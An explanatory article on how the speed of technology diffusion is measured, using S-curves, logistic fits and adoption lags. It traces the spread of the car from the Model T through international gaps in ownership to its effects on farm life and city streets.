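# How long cars, air travel and the internet took to change daily life

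## How the speed of a technology's spread is measured

Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology over time through the people, households, firms or countries that could use it. The economist Joseph Schumpeter described it as the third stage in the life of a new technology, after invention and innovation (first bringing the invention to market). Economic and social benefits appear only during diffusion, as Fink, Menéndez and Raffo point out in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization study of 31 technologies in 139 countries.

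The car, commercial aviation and the internet are standard cases of a technology's spread. Each began with a few enthusiasts or officials and became part of ordinary life for most people in rich countries. Published estimates of how long that took can differ by decades for the same technology, because researchers choose different starting and ending events and count different users.

### Starting and stopping the clock

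An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, opens with the claim that technology adoption is accelerating. It lists nearly 80 years for the telegraph, 60 for the landline telephone, 33 for electric power, 15 for colour television and 12 for social media. These figures do fall, but they don't all end at the same point. The telegraph's 80 years run from its first use by a railway in 1839 to its peak around 1920, while the telephone's 60 years end at 80% adoption. The telegraph's figure would be shorter if it ended at 80% of its peak, but the list doesn't show by how much.

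The starting point is also open to choice, because researchers have to decide which year to treat as a technology's invention date. Fink and colleagues use 1885 for the car and 1983 for the internet. For the electric car they use 1973, the year of a General Motors prototype for city driving, although dealers were selling electric cars around 1900. These choices directly affect the adoption lag, the estimated number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Setting the invention date ten years earlier makes every country's lag ten years longer.

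Other authors start from the first version sold widely to ordinary buyers. The wait before a technology takes off can be long. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, cite work by Bento and Wilson on 16 energy technologies, whose "formative phase" lasted 22 years on average. This phase begins with the first two successive years of commercial sales and ends when 2.5% of potential users have the technology.

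The end point is often set at half of all households because that is easy to observe. Saturation, the point at which growth levels off, is harder to use. *Beyond Leaders and Laggards* (2025), a study of renewable energy in off-grid communities, treats the timing of saturation as an inconsistent measure for comparing adopters. Researchers also cannot date saturation with confidence until some years afterwards. Ownership figures do not directly measure changes in routine, such as driving to work or flying on holiday.

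The measured speed also depends on whether ownership is counted by household or by person. If every household in a country has four members and one car, ownership is 100% of households, or 25 cars per 100 people. If each household then gets a second car, the household figure stays at 100% while the per-person figure doubles. The area covered matters too. Countries take up a technology at different times, so a world total normally rises more slowly than the figure for any one country.

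A technology's share of new sales also differs from its share of everything in use. Grubler and colleagues give the example of catalytic converters in American cars. Within a year of the regulation, nearly every new car had one, but it took 10 years for them to reach 80% of the cars on the road and 20 years to reach 98%. In Brazil, cars able to run on either petrol or ethanol made up 90% of new sales in 2009. A year later they were 40% of registered cars, and the Brazilian ethanol they burned supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport. Any of these three percentages could be used to measure the progress of the switch. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) lists confusing total stocks, yearly additions and market shares among the common errors in reading diffusion data.

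### Breadth and depth of use

Breadth of use, which economists call the extensive margin, is the share of people, households or firms that use a technology. Depth of use, the intensive margin, is how much those who have the technology use it. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, explain the difference with payment cards. The number of card payments per person is the share of people who hold a card multiplied by the average number of payments per cardholder.

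Total use of a technology can grow much faster than the share of people who own it. In a hypothetical country where half of adults hold a payment card and each holder uses it 10 times a year, there are 5 card payments per adult. If 80% of adults later hold a card and use it 100 times a year, there are 80. Ownership has grown by 60%, while payments per adult have grown sixteenfold. A survey of ownership alone would miss most of that change.

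Totals that count how heavily a technology is used, as well as how widely, come in awkward units such as kilowatt-hours, passenger-kilometres or computers per head, so researchers often convert them into years. Comin and Mestieri define a country's "usage lag" as the number of years since the United States last had that country's current level of use. Spain in 2002 had about as many personal computers per person as the United States in 1989, a usage lag of 13 years. The usage lag differs from the adoption lag because it reflects both how late a country got a technology and how lightly the country uses it. To separate the two effects, Fink and colleagues compare the shapes of countries' usage curves. Late arrival shifts a country's curve to the right on the time axis, and light use shifts it down.

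### Hybrid corn and the S-curve

Much of the economics of diffusion goes back to a study of hybrid corn that Zvi Griliches did as a doctoral student at the University of Chicago. He wanted to know why American farmers had taken up hybrid seed so unevenly. Breeders produced this seed by crossing inbred lines, and it yielded more than the older wind-pollinated varieties. In Iowa the share of corn land planted with hybrids rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. In Alabama it did not reach a tenth of its eventual level until about 1948.

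Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, plotted the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed over time in 31 states and 132 smaller districts. Almost everywhere the share rose slowly, then fast, then slowly again as it neared a limit, forming an S-shaped curve. He summarized each curve with three numbers. The origin was the year an area reached 10% of its eventual level, the slope was the rate of spread after that, and the ceiling was the level at which the curve flattened out. For Iowa he estimated an origin around 1936, a slope of 1.02 and a ceiling of 100% of corn land. For Alabama he estimated an origin around 1948, a slope of 0.51 and a ceiling of 80%.

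Griliches explained when adoption began separately from how fast it spread. He called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing" because breeders had to develop new seed for each climate and soil. There were hardly any good hybrids for the South before the mid-1940s, so adoption began late in Alabama more because seed was lacking than because farmers were reluctant. Griliches argued that seed producers went first to the areas with the densest market, and that farmers switched faster where the gain in profit was larger.

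Griliches's measure, the share of corn acres planted with hybrid seed, combined how many farmers used the seed with how much of their land they planted with it. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), he noted that almost no farmers planted all their corn land with hybrids the first time they tried them, so the share of farmers who had tried the seed was higher than the share of acres planted with it.

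Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, accepts Griliches's curve but disputes his explanation for it. Hybrids out-yielded the old varieties in nearly all of the Iowa field trials between 1926 and 1940, but farmers could not save hybrid seed for the next year, and Sutch finds no clear economic advantage to hybrids in 1936. He attributes their early adoption to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still had a financial stake in it. The droughts of 1934 and 1936, which one hybrid survived notably well, then led more farmers to switch. Either explanation would produce an S-shaped curve. Griliches himself later described time in his curve as "essentially exogenous", meaning that the equation relates adoption to the date without including its causes.

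Sutch's dates for hybrid corn also show how much the measured time depends on the start and end points. Donald Jones, an agricultural scientist, worked out the practical method of crossing in 1917–18, and the first commercial sale came in 1925. Hybrids covered 0.1% of American corn land in 1933 and 96.3% in 1960. They therefore took about 42 years from invention, or 35 from first sale, to cover nearly all American corn land. Iowa went from 10% to 90% in a little over 4 years.

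### The logistic formula

The curve that Griliches fitted is the logistic function, still the usual model of an S-curve:

Y = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

Y is the level of use in year t, for instance cars per 100 people. K is the ceiling, the level where the curve flattens. The year t₀ is the midpoint, when use is half the ceiling and grows fastest. The growth rate, r, is Griliches's slope, and a larger r means a steeper S. The term exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Growth in any year is proportional to both the level already reached and the share of the ceiling not yet reached, so it is slow at the start and the end.

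Turning r into years takes a few steps. Write y for Y/K, the share of the ceiling reached. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(y / (1 − y)) = r(t − t₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 10% of the ceiling the left side is ln(1/9), or −2.197. At 90% it is ln(9), or +2.197. Subtracting one from the other gives 4.39 = r × (the years between them), so the time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling is 4.39/r. With the slopes above, that is 4.3 years for Iowa and 8.6 for Alabama.

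The same rearrangement gives the time to reach other end points. Going from 1% to 50% takes 4.60/r, close enough to the 4.39/r for going from 10% to 90% that Grubler and colleagues treat the two as one "turnover time". They were responding to Benjamin Sovacool, an energy researcher who had collected cases of rapid change and measured them up to 25% of the market, where the older studies he cited had used 50%. They estimated that this difference alone halved his times. On a logistic curve, that is correct if the measurement starts at 10%, but if it starts at 1%, stopping at 25% instead of 50% shortens the time by only about a quarter.

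*The Diffusion of Innovations* (Trajtenberg and Yitzhaki, 1982) proposes a measure that needs no thresholds, Gini's expected mean difference. Here it is the average gap between the adoption dates of two adopters picked at random. On a logistic curve it equals 2/r, which is about two years for corn in Iowa.

### One set of car figures, several speeds

These calculations need a value for the ceiling, which nobody knows while a technology is still spreading. The United States had 6 cars per 100 people in 1919 and 19 in 1929. If the ceiling was 25, or one car for each household of four, the country had reached 24% of it in 1919 and 76% in 1929. The logarithms are −1.153 and +1.153, a rise of 2.306 in ten years, so r is 0.231 and the time from 10% to 90% is about 19 years. If the ceiling was 50, the shares are 12% and 38% and the logarithms are −1.992 and −0.490, so r falls to 0.150 and the time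 rises to about 29 years.

| Assumed ceiling (cars per 100 people) | Share of ceiling reached in 1929 | r | Midpoint | Years from 10% to 90% | Cars added per 100 people a year, at the fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76% | 0.231 | 1924 | 19 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 38% | 0.150 | 1932 | 29 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 19% | 0.130 | 1940 | 34 | 3.3 |

Raising the ceiling further changes little, since no ceiling puts the time above about 38 years. In the last column, the "slower" spread adds more cars each year at its fastest, because 4.39/r measures how quickly a country approaches its own ceiling and ignores how high that ceiling is. So a country can look quick simply because its ceiling is lower. Grubler and colleagues observe that Japan compressed its growth in car ownership into a few decades after 1950, and that by the 1990s it had only slightly more cars per person than the United States had in the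 1930s.

How far to trust the S shape depends on the measure. Comin and Mestieri tested the logistic curve on 3,921 pairs of technology and country, using totals that include depth, and it fitted badly in 53% of them. In 1,098 pairs the ceiling kept rising. In Tanzania the estimated growth rate for cars per person was negative because the population grew faster than the number of cars. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, are more confident in the S shape. Using a more flexible curve than the logistic, they find remarkably similar S shapes in 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Their forecasts typically land within a factor of two, even when they start from 5% diffusion. That is good accuracy for forecasts made decades ahead, but a factor of two is the difference between a ceiling of 25 cars and one of 50.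 The sample is also favourable because it contains only mature technologies. Jakhmola, in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, finds that wind and solar power, which are still growing, show a brief acceleration followed by a long, uneven climb.

### From owning to living differently

The spread of the car, the aeroplane and the internet can each be divided into three periods. The first runs from the invention date to the first mass-market product. The second runs from that product to majority use, when more than half of people or households use the technology. The third runs from majority use to a measured change in daily life or production, and its length is called the lag in effects.

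A household can buy a car in an afternoon, but the car can change where the family lives or shops only if other people build roads, petrol stations and repair shops, and businesses move or reorganise. Economists call these changes complementary investments, and they tend to take longer than the purchase. American railways replaced steam locomotives on existing track in about 12 years, by the turnover time that Grubler and colleagues use, but the rail network took 54 years to grow, and the country's transport infrastructure as a whole took 80.

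Hybrid corn had a similar lag. The seed gave its full yield only with synthetic fertiliser and denser planting, and farmers could plant more densely only by giving up horses, which needed wide paths between the rows. Hybrids covered almost all American corn land by 1960, but yields kept rising for decades. Yields were about 25 bushels an acre before 1936 and 135 in 2000–2002. Sutch concludes that nobody can separate the contributions of seed, fertiliser and tractors, because each depended on the others.

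Changes in daily life are hard to attribute to one technology because incomes, laws and other inventions change in the same years. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, which isolate a technology's effect by using differences in access that arose by chance or from an outside cause. These are rare, and they can date an effect only in the places and years where such differences arose. The lag they measure can also be zero or negative, since early buyers may change their habits long before half the population has the technology.

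## How the car went from luxury to household good

Karl Benz, an engineer in Mannheim, built a three-wheeled carriage with a petrol engine in 1885 and patented it in January 1886. The first mass-market car, Ford's Model T, came out in October 1908, 23 years after Benz built his carriage. About 18 years later, half of American households owned a car. No other country went through these stages as quickly, and most of Europe did not reach the American ownership level of 1929 until the 1960s.

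### American registrations since 1898

Car registrations provide yearly counts for the United States from almost the beginning of the car's history. They start at 800 cars in 1898, according to *Automobile Registrations, Passenger Cars, Total for United States*, a series on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The totals below come from the official table, the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900–1995* (1997), and the last column divides them by population. The early figures are partly estimates, because many states did not require registration until after 1910 and Minnesota waited until 1921.

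| Year | Passenger cars (millions) | Cars per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| 1910 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 1919 | 6.7 | 6 |
| 1929 | 23.1 | 19 |
| 1930 | 23.0 | 19 |
| 1933 | 20.7 | 16 |
| 1941 | 29.6 | 22 |
| 1944 | 25.6 | 18 |
| 1950 | 40.3 | 27 |
| 1960 | 61.7 | 34 |
| 1973 | 102.0 | 48 |

Half of households owned a car by about 1926, give or take two years. The date is an estimate because registration offices counted cars, not the households that owned them. Assuming four people per household and no more than one car each, half of households would have had a car when there were 12.5 cars per 100 people, a level the country passed during 1924. The true date is later because firms owned some of the cars and some families had two. By 1929 there were about 76 cars for every 100 households, so ownership could still have been below half only if more than a third of all cars belonged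 to firms or were second cars. That is unlikely, because even in 1960 second and third cars made up less than a quarter of the cars that households owned, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Household Vehicle Ownership* (2015). The 1926 estimate comes from taking a quarter off the registrations of the 1920s.

The number of cars then fell by 11% between 1929 and 1933, as people scrapped old cars faster than they bought new ones. It did not pass its 1929 level until 1936. If second cars and company cars were as common as assumed above, the Depression pushed the share of households with a car back to about half. During the Second World War, manufacturers stopped making cars for civilians, and registrations dropped by 14% between 1941 and 1944. They recovered by 1947 and doubled between 1945 and 1955.

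The United States now has several times as many vehicles per person as it had cars in the mid-1930s, when the car's S-curve could easily have seemed to reach its ceiling at 19 cars per 100 people. Counting trucks and buses as well as cars, the Department of Energy puts the total at 219 vehicles per 1,000 people in 1929, 324 in 1950, 615 in 1973 and 771 in 1995. This wider count is better for recent decades because the official tables class minivans and sport utility vehicles as trucks from 1985 on.

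Much of the later growth came from households owning more than one vehicle. In 1960, 21.5% of households had no vehicle and another 21.5% had two or more. By 2020, 8.5% had none and 59% had two or more, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Percentage of Households by Number of Vehicles, 1960-2020*. That source links the second car to rising living standards and the growing number of women in paid work.

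### How far the price fell

In 1906 every new car on the American market cost more than the country's output per person, which was $336. In 1940 output per person was $754, and 59 models cost that much or less. *Quality-Adjusted Prices for the American Automobile Industry* (Raff and Trajtenberg, 1996), the source of these figures, examines how much of the change came from lower prices and how much from better cars. A simple average of prices can't separate the two, because a typical car of 1940 differed from one of 1906 in size, power and almost every mechanical part.

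They used hedonic regression, a method that treats the price of a product as the sum of what buyers pay for its features. From the tables that trade magazines printed at the time of the New York Auto Show, they collected prices and features for more than 11,000 versions of cars, covering every second year from 1906 to 1940. For each pair of neighbouring years they then fitted an equation of this kind:

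ln(price) = c + b₁ × wheelbase + b₂ × engine size + (terms for the mechanical systems) + a × D

Wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles, is a proxy for the car's size. The mechanical terms cover features such as the type of clutch, brakes and suspension. D is 0 for cars from the earlier year and 1 for those from the later year, so a captures the change in price between two cars with the same listed features. The percentage change is exp(a) − 1. The estimate of a for 1906 to 1908 is −0.36, and exp(−0.36) is 0.70, so the price of a comparable car fell by 30% in two years.

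Linking these two-year changes gives a price index for the whole period. Adjusted for inflation, it falls from 100 in 1906 to about 15 in 1940, a decline of a little over 5% a year, or a halving every 13 years. In 1993 dollars, the average car on offer in 1906 cost $52,640, and a car of the same quality in 1940 cost about $8,100.

The average car actually on sale in 1940 cost $16,565 in the same dollars, because it was a better car. Actual prices had therefore fallen by about 3% a year, and Raff and Trajtenberg attribute the other 2 points to rising quality. They credit 60% of the total fall to cheaper production and 40% to better cars, but advise caution with this split because a simpler design can make a car cheaper to build, so some design advances may be counted as production gains. Stronger competition or cheaper materials can also lower prices without any change in how factories work.

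The price of comparable cars fell about 11% a year between 1906 and 1918, to about a quarter of its starting level. That was roughly half the rate that other economists found for personal computers between 1982 and 1988. Raff and Trajtenberg joined their price series to one by the economist Robert Gordon that runs to the early 1980s, and found that most of the century's fall came before 1920. Cheaper cars therefore explain little of the climb in car ownership after 1945, and rising incomes are the more likely cause.

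The 5% estimate is probably too low for the years when the car became a mass-market good. The regressions give each model on sale the same weight, whether it sold a few hundred or a million, and Ford offered very few models. By 1922–24, a separate index for the cheapest Ford had fallen to less than half the level of the general index. The method also misses the gain to people who could not have bought any car before. If a small, plain car appears at a price in line with its size and power, the index does not change, even though many families can now afford to drive.

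### The Model T

Ford's Model T was small and plain, but it was much cheaper than its size and power would suggest, in some years by 40%. Eli, Hausman and Rhode (2025) argue in *The Model T* that it partly explains why Americans took up the car so quickly and why other countries lagged.

Before 1908, manufacturers designed cars for wealthy customers, and the few cheap models were poorly made. More than half of the cars sold in 1908 cost over $1,375, while a factory worker earned $518 a year. The Model T was built with a light, strong vanadium steel and weighed only about 1,200 pounds, so a small engine could pull it. It stood high enough off the ground for unpaved roads, and farmers who already knew petrol engines could repair it themselves.

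Ford cut the cost of building the Model T by changing how its factory worked. Assembling a chassis took 12.5 hours of labour in the summer of 1913, but only 2 hours and 38 minutes that December, when the chassis moved past workers on an assembly line. In 1914 Ford made 260,722 cars with 13,000 employees, about 20 per employee, while all other American car companies together made a little over 4 per employee. Ford passed much of the saving on to buyers. After inflation, the Model T's price halved between 1909 and 1915 and halved again by 1921.

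Annual output of the Model T rose from about 10,700 in its first year to more than 2 million in 1923. Fords, nearly all of them Model Ts, made up 29% of the passenger cars on American roads in 1914, 42% in 1917 and half in 1926. These shares do not prove that the Model T made the market bigger, because its buyers might otherwise have bought another car. Eli and colleagues therefore looked at who the buyers were and where they lived.

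### From rich cities to farm states

At the end of 1909 the United States had one car for every 300 people, and Arkansas had 790 cars in all. Eli and colleagues compare the car of that time to a yacht today, something the rich owned for pleasure and display. The states with the most cars per head were then California, Rhode Island and Massachusetts. Ten years later they were South Dakota, Nebraska and Iowa. Within California, ownership in 1907 was highest in and around San Francisco and Los Angeles, but by 1921 most of the leading counties were in the farming country of the Central Valley.

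Eli and colleagues related cars per head in each state to income, population density and literacy in 1900, 1909, 1919 and 1929. They estimated the income elasticity of car ownership, which is the percentage difference in ownership that goes with a 1% difference in income. Economists call a good a luxury when this elasticity is above one, because richer people then spend a larger share of their income on it. For cars it was well above one in 1909 and well below one in 1919. *Transportation Revolution* (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2021), an earlier draft by the same economists, gives 0.29 for 1919 and 0.32 for 1929 from a nearly identical calculation, so a state with 10% more income per person than another had only about 3% more cars per head.

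Population density made little difference to car ownership in 1909, but by 1919, among states with the same income and literacy, the more thinly populated ones had more cars. States with higher literacy also had more cars, possibly because income was spread more equally in those states.

The elasticities are rough because they come from 48 states and the income figures for several of the years are extrapolated from other dates. Errors in income figures usually pull an estimate towards zero, so the true figure for 1919 may be higher than 0.29. Still, the maps, the regressions and the accounts of people who lived through the change all support the same conclusion. Before the Model T, farmers mostly disliked cars, which frightened horses and killed poultry, and thought of driving as a sport for the rich.

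Car ownership grew fastest in the more rural states after Ford introduced the Model T in 1908. Eli and colleagues sorted the states into four groups by the share of people living in rural areas. Ownership grew at about the same rate in all four groups until 1908. Between 1908 and 1915, it grew by 840% in the least rural group, 1,320% and 1,800% in the next two, and 2,050% in the most rural.

Farm income is another possible explanation. Crop prices soared during the First World War, and *Transportation Revolution* gives this as the reason some Great Plains states overtook California for a few years. The boom must have helped sell cars in Iowa and Nebraska, and it probably shaped the map of 1919. But it can't explain why rural states began to pull ahead between 1909 and 1913, before the war.

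County records from the start of 1923 are the most direct evidence, because they list Fords separately. Fords made up more than 90% of all cars in 17 counties, but under 20% in Manhattan. After allowing for income and literacy, a county whose rural share was 25 percentage points higher than another's had about 75 more Model Ts per 10,000 people and about the same number of cars of other makes. This suggests that farmers were not buying Model Ts in place of other cars.

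Eli and colleagues concede that this is not proof, because farmers might have taken to cars in those years anyway and bought whichever make was cheapest. But no other maker offered a comparable car at the price. Around 1913, the Model T accounted for 96% of all cars sold for less than $600. Farmers were not its only buyers. In 1923, Los Angeles County had more Model Ts than Arkansas and Mississippi combined.

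### Roads, credit and dealers

Dealer networks, credit and attitudes to road building changed along with prices. Ford had about 1,500 dealers in early 1909 and 9,400 in 1923, and they repaired cars as well as selling them. By 1925 buyers were paying for more than three-quarters of all cars, new and used, in instalments, according to the journalist Frederick Lewis Allen's *The Big Change* (1952). Officials had meanwhile found that voters no longer saw road surfacing as a favour to the rich.

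Paved roads, car loans and dealerships made cars more useful or easier to buy, but they were also results of car ownership. Drivers voted for roads, and their petrol taxes and registration fees paid for them. Manufacturers set up loan companies once they had enough customers to justify it, and opened dealerships where people were already buying. In 1929 Maine had 388 miles of paved road and far more cars per head than the neighbouring Canadian provinces of New Brunswick and Nova Scotia, which had 52 paved miles between them. A regression of cars on paved miles would show a strong link whichever one caused the other.

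Eli and colleagues think economic historians have written a great deal about the tractor and very little about the car because car purchases are harder to explain. A farmer bought a tractor to produce crops, and a researcher can work out whether it cost less than horses on a farm of a given size. Families bought cars to commute, shop, carry goods and go on outings, and most of what affected their decision depended on how many other people had cars.

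Credit is a weak explanation for the gap between America and Europe. An American government report found that instalment plans covered about 61% of car sales in Europe in 1927, compared with 64% in the United States. Fuel was not much of an obstacle, since country drug stores already sold petrol for cleaning.

Ford's price is easier to treat as a cause of rising car ownership than roads or credit, because Ford set it in Detroit for the whole country and road-building in one county could hardly affect it. But price alone does not explain why car ownership varied within the United States. Delivery made a Model T about 15% more expensive in San Francisco and Los Angeles than in Detroit, yet California had more cars per person than almost any other state.

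### Why other countries lagged

In 1929 Canada had 54% as many motor vehicles per head as the United States, Australia 39%, Britain 14% and Germany 4%. Americans were early buyers of most new goods, but their lead in cars was unusually large. Germany had 30% as many telephones per head as the United States, and Canada 82%. Between 1913 and 1929 Britain rose from 17% to 25% of the American level in telephones per head but fell from 36% to 14% in motor vehicles.

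The First World War probably doesn't explain why car ownership lagged in Britain and France, although the number of private cars in both countries fell during it. Neutral Switzerland lagged in the same way, and a war that damaged incomes should have held back telephones too.

Canada is a better comparison. It entered the war in 1914, yet its car registrations grew faster than those of the United States over the next four years. People in most provinces also lived much like their neighbours across the border. Eli and colleagues compared the provinces with the adjoining states and found that in 1919 every state had more cars per head except New York, which had slightly fewer than Ontario. British Columbia had 453 cars per 10,000 people and Washington state 1,006, while Manitoba had 524 and North Dakota 1,261.

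Canadians were poorer than Americans on average, but that explains only part of the gap in car ownership. Average income in Canada in 1929 was higher than in ten American states, yet only Alabama had fewer cars per head than Canada. Population density doesn't explain the gap either, since Manitoba was no more crowded than North Dakota.

Price is a more likely reason that other countries had fewer cars than the United States. Eli and colleagues searched old newspapers for Ford advertisements and found Model T prices in 18 countries for 1914 and 19 for 1922. The car cost more in every one of them than in the United States, by about 20–50% in Canada and 20–150% elsewhere. These countries had few cars, but many of those were Fords. The Model T made up 45% of cars in Canada in 1926, close to its share in the United States, and Fords made up 42% of all motor vehicles in the Netherlands at the start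 of 1928.

Tariffs account for some of the extra cost. Canada charged 35% on imported cars until 1926, and Japan charged the same rate in 1914. Cars built locally should have avoided the tariff, and Ford had a factory in Windsor, Ontario, just across the river from Detroit, so engineers could easily visit. The plant also supplied most of the British Empire, and Henry Ford thought its size put it at no disadvantage. Yet the Model T cost more in Canada than in the United States, and Eli and colleagues do not fully explain why. Canada's duty of about 30% on imported parts may be part of the answer.

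In Europe, Ford's own decisions and local rivals also hurt sales. For some time after the war, the company would not build a right-hand-drive Model T for British drivers. Morris outsold Ford in Britain in 1924. In France, Citroën offered a small car in 1922 for about the same price as the Model T. The Citroën had much less power, but by 1925 Citroën was making more than twice as many cars in France as Ford.

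Eli and colleagues do not calculate how many more cars foreigners would have bought at American prices, because they have no estimate of how strongly buyers responded to price. For *Early 20th Century American Exceptionalism* (2019), Cheng, Crucini and colleagues collected the number and value of American cars shipped to other countries between 1913 and 1940. The 2022 revision of the paper estimates a price elasticity of about 3.8 across 23 countries. At that elasticity, a price 20% higher would halve the number of cars, since 1.2 to the power of 3.8 is 2.0, and half is roughly what Canada had. This is only a rough check, because the elasticity describes all American cars and not the Model T alone, but it suggests that even the low end of the Canadian price difference was large enough to matter.

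By one estimate, the United States had 46 times as many cars per person in 1928–29 as the median country in a sample of 23. The number of cars in each country was estimated by adding up imports and local production and assuming that a fifth of the stock wore out each year. For the United States this gives 120 cars per 1,000 people, well below the 190 in the registration figures, so the ratio is approximate. The sample also includes many poor countries, among them Peru and the Philippines.

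They then listed what made owning a car more expensive abroad. For the median country, the exporter's extra markup, shipping and tariffs each added roughly 20%, and distribution by local dealers added about 30%. The largest item was fuel, because they counted the higher petrol taxes abroad as equivalent to more than doubling the price of the car. That probably overstates the barrier in Europe, because it assumes that foreign cars burned as much petrol as American ones, while European makers sold cars with smaller engines.

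With these barriers and the differences in income, the model predicts a gap of 42 to 1. If every country had the American income, the gap would fall to 7.1 to 1. Equal fuel costs would then reduce it to 2.8 to 1, and removing the other four barriers would leave 2.3 to 1. The model does not include roads, petrol stations and repair shops, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that these account for the rest.

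The split between price and income is much less certain than their combined share of the gap. The 2019 version attributed 62% of the gap to price barriers and 38% to income. In the 2022 version, if each halving of the gap counts equally, the shares work out to about 39% for price and 61% for income, almost the reverse. The abstract of the published article, *Early 20th century American exceptionalism* (2025), gives only their combined share, which is over 80%.

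The reasons other countries had fewer cars than the United States probably depend partly on the country. Income matters a great deal in a comparison with the median of a sample that includes much of Latin America, but it explains far less about rich countries. Switzerland's output per person in 1929 was two-thirds higher than Alabama's, yet Switzerland had 142 cars per 10,000 people and Alabama had 936. For Switzerland and Canada, the price of buying and running a car is a more convincing explanation, along with a shortage of roads and garages.

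Within nearly every country, price was the main influence on changes in car numbers over time. Cheng and colleagues find that the falling American price accounts for 64% of the changes in the median country between 1913 and 1940, and income for 22%. Their income elasticity of about 3 is far above the 0.3 that Eli and colleagues found among American states in the 1920s. The two elasticities measure different things, but the contrast is consistent with cars remaining a luxury in most of the world after they had ceased to be one in the United States.

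### When other countries reached the American level of 1929

The United States had 219 motor vehicles per 1,000 people in 1929, counting cars, trucks and buses. By national registration counts, France, Britain and West Germany passed that level in the mid to late 1960s and Italy at about the start of the 1970s, some 35 to 40 years after the United States. Japan passed it in the early 1970s, but would have done so several years later if only passenger cars were counted, because trucks made up an unusually large part of its fleet. China reached it in about 2022, 93 years after the United States, when it had roughly 319 million motor vehicles, not counting motorcycles, for 1.41 billion people, or 226 per 1,000.

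France reached California's 1926 level of vehicle ownership only in 1974. Eli and colleagues suspect, but do not try to measure, that this delay still affects how people travel. In 1926 Los Angeles had more than 1,000 miles of streetcar lines, but private companies ran them and could not compete with cheap cars. By 1974 the French state was paying for public transport, so it did not have to outcompete cars to survive. The gap in ownership has mostly closed, with the United States going from about seven times as many vehicles per head as France in 1929 to 22% more in 2020.

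## How the car changed where and how people lived

The car changed American life at different speeds. Farm families with cars were making more trips by the 1910s. By about 1930, soon after half of households had a car, pedestrians had lost their customary right to use the whole street. Suburbs are older than the car, but American cities spread out fastest in the 1940s. The interstate highways kept drawing people out of city centres into the 1980s. Congress first allowed the federal government to set safety standards for new cars in 1966.

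### Farm trips and Sunday drives

In 1920 the average farm family had to travel three miles to church, five to market, six to a high school or doctor and fourteen to a hospital, according to a government survey cited by the historian Michael Berger in *Farmers, Flivvers, and Family Life*. A shopping trip by wagon took half a working day, and farm women felt the isolation most. With a car, a woman could go to an afternoon club meeting and still be home in time to make supper. "You can't go to town in a bathtub!" one farm wife replied in the 1920s when an investigator asked why her family had bought a car before indoor plumbing.

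Berger's evidence comes mostly from rural sociologists and farm writers of the time, a few of whom counted trips. In Monona County, Iowa, farmers took six to twelve longer trips a year, and 10 to 15% of people went on an annual holiday by car. At Yellowstone National Park in 1926, farmers were the largest occupational group among visitors who came by motor vehicle, more than twice the size of any other. Families visited neighbours more often but for less time, whereas they used to stay the whole afternoon after spending hours on the road by buggy. Berger warns that radio, films and rural electrification arrived in the same period, so the car cannot be given all the credit for ending isolation, though its link to travel is more direct.

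Horses took much longer to disappear. At first, a car could spare a farmer's horses some work without replacing them. A farm writer pointed out in 1912 that an evening drive by car left the horses fresh for the next day's work. Tractors and trucks later took over the heavy work. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the mid-1910s and still had about 3 million in 1960.

The best-known record of the car's effect on a town is *Middletown* (1929), Robert and Helen Lynd's study of Muncie, Indiana, begun in 1924. They thought the car and the cinema had added something new to the town's leisure. The car had cut into the long Sunday dinner, and in the warmer half of the year it often reduced the evening meal to a quick bite. Boys and girls who went for a drive went without their parents about 40% of the time. Couples could now court away from the family parlour and the neighbours,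 though Berger doubts that anyone will ever have the statistics to show how far this changed sexual behaviour.

In the 1970s, teenagers' social life in Muncie looked much as it had in the 1920s. Caplow, a sociologist who led a new study of the city that decade, found the resemblance "almost disturbing". If the car did change how young people spent their time, most of the change had probably happened by 1924.

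Ministers also blamed the car for emptier churches. *Six decades of religion in Middletown*, by Caplow, Bahr and Chadwick, describes religion and recreation competing for Sunday during the 1920s. Muncie's Protestants told the Lynds that the Sunday drive threatened attendance. Catholic magazines never raised the problem, according to *An Answer to Prayer or Something to Pray About?* (2016), an essay on Catholics and the car. This may be because Catholics had a stricter duty to attend Mass.

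### Who could use the street

In 1910 most city people thought of the street as a public space open to anyone, including children at play, who did not endanger or obstruct others. Norton (2007) argues in *Street Rivals* that this idea had to change before engineers could rebuild cities for cars. People bought cars largely because they were faster than horses, but custom and law were against driving faster than a horse in town. In 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was 10 miles an hour. Judges and juries usually sided with pedestrians in accident cases.

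Traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the decade before. About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Car businesses paid for a large campaign against the law, and voters rejected it by 7 to 1. Norton writes that the industry learned from the scare to fight for its place in the city and to persuade pedestrians that they were responsible for their own safety.

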